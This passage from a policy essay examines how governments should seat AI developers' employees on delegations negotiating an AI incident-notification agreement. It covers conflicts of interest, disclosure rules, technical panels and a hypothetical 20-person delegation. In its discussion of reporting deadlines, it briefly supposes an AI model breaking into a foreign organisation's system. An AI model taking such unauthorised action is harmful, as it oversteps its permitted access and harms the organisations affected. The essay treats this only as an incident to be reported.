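New Zealand's advisers may sit with the officials, but may address the meeting only at the request of the head of delegation and may not vote. The American draft allowed a non-government member to explain a technical or factual point if this would advance the government's aims or if that person could explain it best. It prohibited such members from negotiating at any time, whereas FAO's manual allows them to negotiate with the head's express permission.

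The argument for letting company experts speak is that they can persuade other governments. Scott Harris, a former American telecommunications official, told RCR Wireless that their expertise makes them good at convincing others to accept American views. But a technical statement can settle a political question. If an engineer says that a company "can't" report within a day, the other delegations need to know whether this is impossible or merely expensive, and an official should be able to tell them. When other delegations start asking the company's employee what the country would accept, the employee has in effect become a negotiator.

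Under the American draft, the head of the delegation could remove a member for harming its work, but not for giving colleagues unwelcome views in good faith. Nor could the head remove a member for declining to advise on a subject because their views might harm the government's position. This second protection lets a business delegate step aside when the employer's interest conflicts with the country's.

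### Conflicts of interest

New Zealand's advisers must act in good faith, promote the country's interests at the session and avoid damaging its international relations. Applicants provide information about themselves and their own interests, and sign a statement accepting the conditions. These duties don't remove an adviser's conflicts of interest. An AI developer's employee could sign the statement and still depend for their salary and career on a company that would lose money if the country's proposal succeeded.

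Governments also need to decide what legal status a business representative has, because that determines which rules apply to them. This status was unclear in the commodity talks that GAO reviewed in *Role of the Private Sector in International Commodity Negotiations Needs Revision* (1978). GAO found that advisers did not fully meet the criteria for industry representatives, and questioned whether those in the coffee negotiations were special government employees, bound by conflict-of-interest law.

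In 1982 Congress exempted some private-sector telecommunications delegates from four conflict-of-interest provisions, including the one on matters that affect a person's own finances. The exemption, which appears in the notes to the US Code's *Compensation to Members of Congress, officers, and others* (2021), covers delegates whom the government designates to speak for the United States or represent its interests on a particular matter. The Secretary of State, or someone acting for the Secretary, must certify that no government employee on the delegation is as well qualified on that matter and that the designation serves the national interest. The delegate must also file the financial disclosure report required of special government employees.

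The certificate makes a senior official responsible for the choice and limits the exemption to one matter. But the law lifts the conflict-of-interest rules when the government has nobody equally qualified to check the delegate's advice. The report goes to the State Department, so it may not help outsiders, as the dispute over David Sacks's unpublished disclosure form showed. If the department issued certificates for the same company year after year, that would suggest it had stopped trying to train its own experts.

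Both the American draft and FAO's manual prohibit a person from serving on two delegations at the same session, but neither stops a company from putting different employees on several delegations, as Coca-Cola did at Codex. The American draft expressly allows a delegation member's colleagues to oppose the government's position. For AI talks, a government could require a company to list everyone it has at the negotiation, including people on other countries' delegations and in trade associations. A company that can't or won't provide the list shouldn't have a seat.

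### What to disclose, and whether people comply

The UN climate talks have the newest disclosure rules, but business delegates can avoid the question of who funded their attendance by joining a national delegation. According to Kick Big Polluters Out, the UN has expected all participants to make their affiliations public since COP28. UN Climate Change's *Changes to the registration system and process* explains that, from COP30, observers can also disclose who paid for them to attend and declare that their participation is in line with the climate agreements. The Independent described these disclosures as compulsory, but the secretariat's own page calls them optional. The newspaper also reported that they do not cover people with government or overflow badges.

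Not everyone complies with the older rule on disclosing affiliations, as the COP30 and COP31 lists showed. Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* calls for full disclosure that others can verify, which would be an improvement on a form that lets people enter "guest" as their affiliation.

Disclosure can also come too late. Guidelines from 1979 required the U.S. State Department to publish lists of delegations that included private-sector representatives. It published the 1995 list in December 1996, almost two years after the first meeting listed. By then, nobody could object to a delegate or offer a competing view. An AI delegation should publish each outside member's employer, relevant clients and source of travel money before the talks open. It should also publish what the employer has asked for on each subject, if necessary after the talks end, so that an investigator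 can compare those requests with the negotiated text.

There is much less evidence on whether delegates obey the rules on conduct. Neither the New Zealand guidance nor FAO's manual gives figures on how often heads of delegation have disciplined or removed anyone. The Commerce Department rules of 1976 require American heads of delegation to report private individuals who try to insert themselves into a delegation, but the rules don't show how often this has happened. Selection is easier to check. The USDA report on a Codex meeting in October 2023 lists the American delegate, four government advisers and one non-government adviser. Including only one non-government adviser fits the old draft's tests, although the committee deals with general principles and probably attracts fewer companies than one that sets limits for a product.

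### Exclusion, balanced seats and separate panels

Transparency International wants governments to exclude fossil fuel industry representatives from national delegations. The case for exclusion is strongest when an agreement is meant to restrain the company seeking a seat, as with tobacco. Exclusion is simple to apply and doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. However, the government loses quick access to technical answers, and the company can still lobby ministers at home. Exclusion has failed if the company's wording still appears in the government's proposals, with no record of how it got there.

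A balanced delegation would let other groups challenge what a company says. FAO's manual recommends a balance of consumer, industry and professional groups where practical. One obstacle is money. Consumers Union (1998), which supported the American draft, warned that travel costs often kept public-interest representatives away, and noted that a federal scheme to help with those costs had ended in the early 1980s. A government that wants balance has to pay some of these costs. AI summits have a similar gap. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found that civil society and academics still had little meaningful part in them.

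Equal numbers don't guarantee different views either. The Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* warns that apparently varied participants may all argue for the same position. A delegation could look balanced if it included a developer, a start-up that depends on the developer's models and a professor whose laboratory the developer funds. A government can test this by checking whether the three ever disagree about a clause that would cost the developer money.

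A separate technical panel keeps company experts out of the negotiation but lets officials question them. The panel answers written questions about facts, and the delegation decides what to propose. Chemical companies gave much of their help in a similar way, by opening plants for trial inspections. This arrangement is slower, because a panel at home can't respond to a new proposal right away. The panel can also end up making political decisions that are presented as technical ones, especially if officials ask it where to set a threshold. A delegation has relied too heavily on its panel if no official can defend the panel's wording.

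Governments also need to respond to the advice they get from panels and consultations. At a Geneva meeting reported by the Global Network Initiative, participants complained that AI forums had not shown how outside input shaped the results, as promised. A government could publish a short table listing the advice it received, what it did with each point and why. For talks on AI incidents, it seems best to start with a panel, add a few balanced seats on the delegation for questions that arise during the talks, and give companies no role in deciding how companies are monitored.

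### Should the rules treat business like everyone else?

International organisations face a similar choice about observers. Durkee explains in *Industry Lobbying and "Interest Blind" Access Norms at International Organizations* that most organisations that accredit outside groups do not distinguish trade associations from groups such as Amnesty International, an approach she calls "interest blind". In January 2017, 462 of about 4,600 groups accredited to the UN's Economic and Social Council listed business and industry among their fields, and she thinks the true number was higher because groups report their own fields.

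Durkee says that trade associations bring knowledge and that companies may accept rules more readily if they had a say in them. But she describes how tobacco companies took control of an association of tobacco growers and used it as a front for lobbying at the WHO. In 2016 the WHO adopted separate rules for business. She objects that such rules could push companies to hide behind other groups, and that officials would have to investigate the motives and funding of every applicant. She would instead accept input from everyone and require disclosure, much as domestic lobbying laws do.

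This is a good argument for staying open to written comments and observers. It is less convincing for national delegations, where seats are scarce and members may read confidential papers. A government that gives an AI developer one of those seats is already choosing between interests, so it has to ask what they are. Disclosure also works only if someone checks it, because a front group could fill in the form without revealing whom it represents.

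In a later article, *International Lobbying Law*, Durkee separates two models. In the first, outsiders are lobbyists who register and disclose their interests, while in the second they are partners with a real share in running an institution. She thinks the choice should depend on the institution's purpose and advises reformers to avoid the usual compromise between the two. The first model fits the negotiation over incident notification, while the second might suit a later body that runs the reporting system and needs companies' daily cooperation.

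### What companies told the NYU researchers

*Tech at the Table* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that companies already take part in international AI governance, but that nobody has defined who participates, why, how governments use their input and who answers for the results. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, for example, companies sat with all 193 member states, academics and civil society, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

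The paper draws on a survey of 32 private-sector actors about uneven engagement, fragmented requirements and the difficulty of turning international expectations into internal practice. The largest group of respondents thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve results for both their organisations and the public, which suggests that businesses do not always oppose binding rules.

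The survey result is only weak evidence of what AI companies in general want. The largest group may not have been a majority, so it could have been fewer than 16 of the 32 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and companies that answer a survey on AI governance may be more favourable to it than those that don't. The researchers acknowledge that the sample can't establish the position of the private sector as a whole. A company may also support mandatory rules because it already meets them and its competitors do not.

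The paper proposes three design principles: role-based participation, independently assessable reporting and structural accountability. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, an earlier paper from the same centre, had identified the problems but offered no model. On a national delegation, role-based participation could mean admitting an engineer because they can explain detection times, not because their employer is large or well connected. Reporting would be independently assessable if a government tester could check the engineer's figures. Structural accountability could mean setting the penalties for breaking the rules before anyone takes a seat. The principles don't settle how many seats companies should get, or what to do when nobody outside a company can check its claims.

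### A delegation of 20 for talks on AI incidents

Suppose several governments are negotiating an agreement to notify one another of serious AI incidents. (The United States and China have promised a channel for this but have not publicly said what counts as an incident.) One government sends 20 people. Fifteen are officials: a head and deputy, two treaty lawyers, four AI testers, three specialists in responding to cyberattacks, two people from the defence and economy ministries, and two who handle records and interpretation. The other five are two independent researchers, someone from a consumer group, an engineer from an AI developer, and a security manager from a bank that uses the developer's models.

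Business has only 10% of the seats but two of the five outside places. The bank's manager is included because the bank would like to hear about problems early, whereas the developer, which would have to report incidents, may prefer few reports.

| Subject | What companies supply | How they take part | Who decides the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Descriptions of past failures and near misses | Panel at home; both business delegates may explain facts in the room | Officials, after independent researchers test the wording |
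| Reporting deadlines | Times taken to detect and confirm past incidents | Written evidence; delegates answer questions | Officials |
| Trade secrets | A completed trial report, with sensitive details marked | Panel at home | Officials and lawyers |
| Verification | A site for a trial check and a record of its cost | Host of the trial; no business delegate in the session | Officials, with independent researchers |

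The panel could test draft wording for the **definition** on past cases. For example, if there were 30 cases, "serious harm in another country" might cover 6, and adding "or unauthorised access to another organisation's systems" might raise the total to 11. The developer's engineer can explain what happened in the five extra cases and how often harmless tests would trigger a report. Whether other governments should hear about those cases is a political question. Some of the 30 cases should come from sources other than the developer, which could otherwise leave out cases that make a narrow definition look bad.

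The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. Suppose a model breaks into a foreign system on Monday morning, the developer's monitor flags it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and staff confirm it at 9 a.m. on Friday. A 24-hour deadline would end on Thursday morning if it ran from detection and on Saturday morning if it ran from confirmation. A developer could therefore accept the 24-hour limit but gain two days by having it run from confirmation, and it might also delay confirming the incident. The delegation could propose a brief first notice after detection and a fuller report later, with a separate deadline for the government to pass the notice on to other countries.

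A general warning from the developer about trade secrets is of little use. It would be better to ask the developer, the bank and other companies to complete a draft report form for an imaginary incident and give a reason for each detail they would withhold. A government tester and an independent researcher can then check whether those details would help a competitor. If the developer marks nearly every line as secret, including the date, it may have reasons other than protecting trade secrets.

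The conflict of interest is sharpest on **verification**, because the agreement would check whether companies like the developer had concealed incidents. The developer can host a trial in which officials compare its internal records with its report, and can comment on the cost and disruption. It should not see the fall-back positions or attend the delegation's discussion of how intrusive the checks should be. The bank's manager should also stay out, since the bank is a customer and may depend on the developer's goodwill. Without them, the delegation may accept a check that can't work in practice. If officials can't answer basic questions about the trial, they should adjourn and send written questions home instead of calling in the engineer.

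### If only one domestic company has the expertise

If the developer were the only company in the country that builds such models, its engineer would have an excellent claim to speak for the country under the American telecommunications test, since no official could match the engineer's knowledge. But the rest of the delegation would also find it hard to notice if the engineer were wrong or had left something out. A government should therefore add a third condition to the two in that law, requiring that someone without a stake in the company be able to check the advice.

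The delegation would still have 20 people, but the developer would lose its permanent seat to a specialist from abroad, such as a researcher at another country's public AI testing body, working under contract and a duty of secrecy. The specialist's home government may have different aims for the agreement, so the contract should cover technical checks only, and the specialist should not read the delegation's fall-back positions. The bank would keep its seat, though its manager can't replace the developer's knowledge.

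The developer would answer written questions at home, and officials would ask for the logs or test results behind each important answer. Former employees could help interpret these records if they no longer held shares in the company. If only the company could answer a question, the head of delegation could admit its engineer for that agenda item, with the foreign specialist present, and ask the engineer to leave before the delegation discussed what to offer.

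If the company refuses to help without a permanent seat, the government could use whatever legal powers it has to demand the information, or ask other governments whether their developers can supply it. If neither works, negotiating a short agreement on basic notification and postponing the technical annex would be safer than letting one company write terms that nobody else on the delegation understands. Incidents could go unreported in the meantime, so the government should set a date for returning to the annex and start hiring the testers it lacks.
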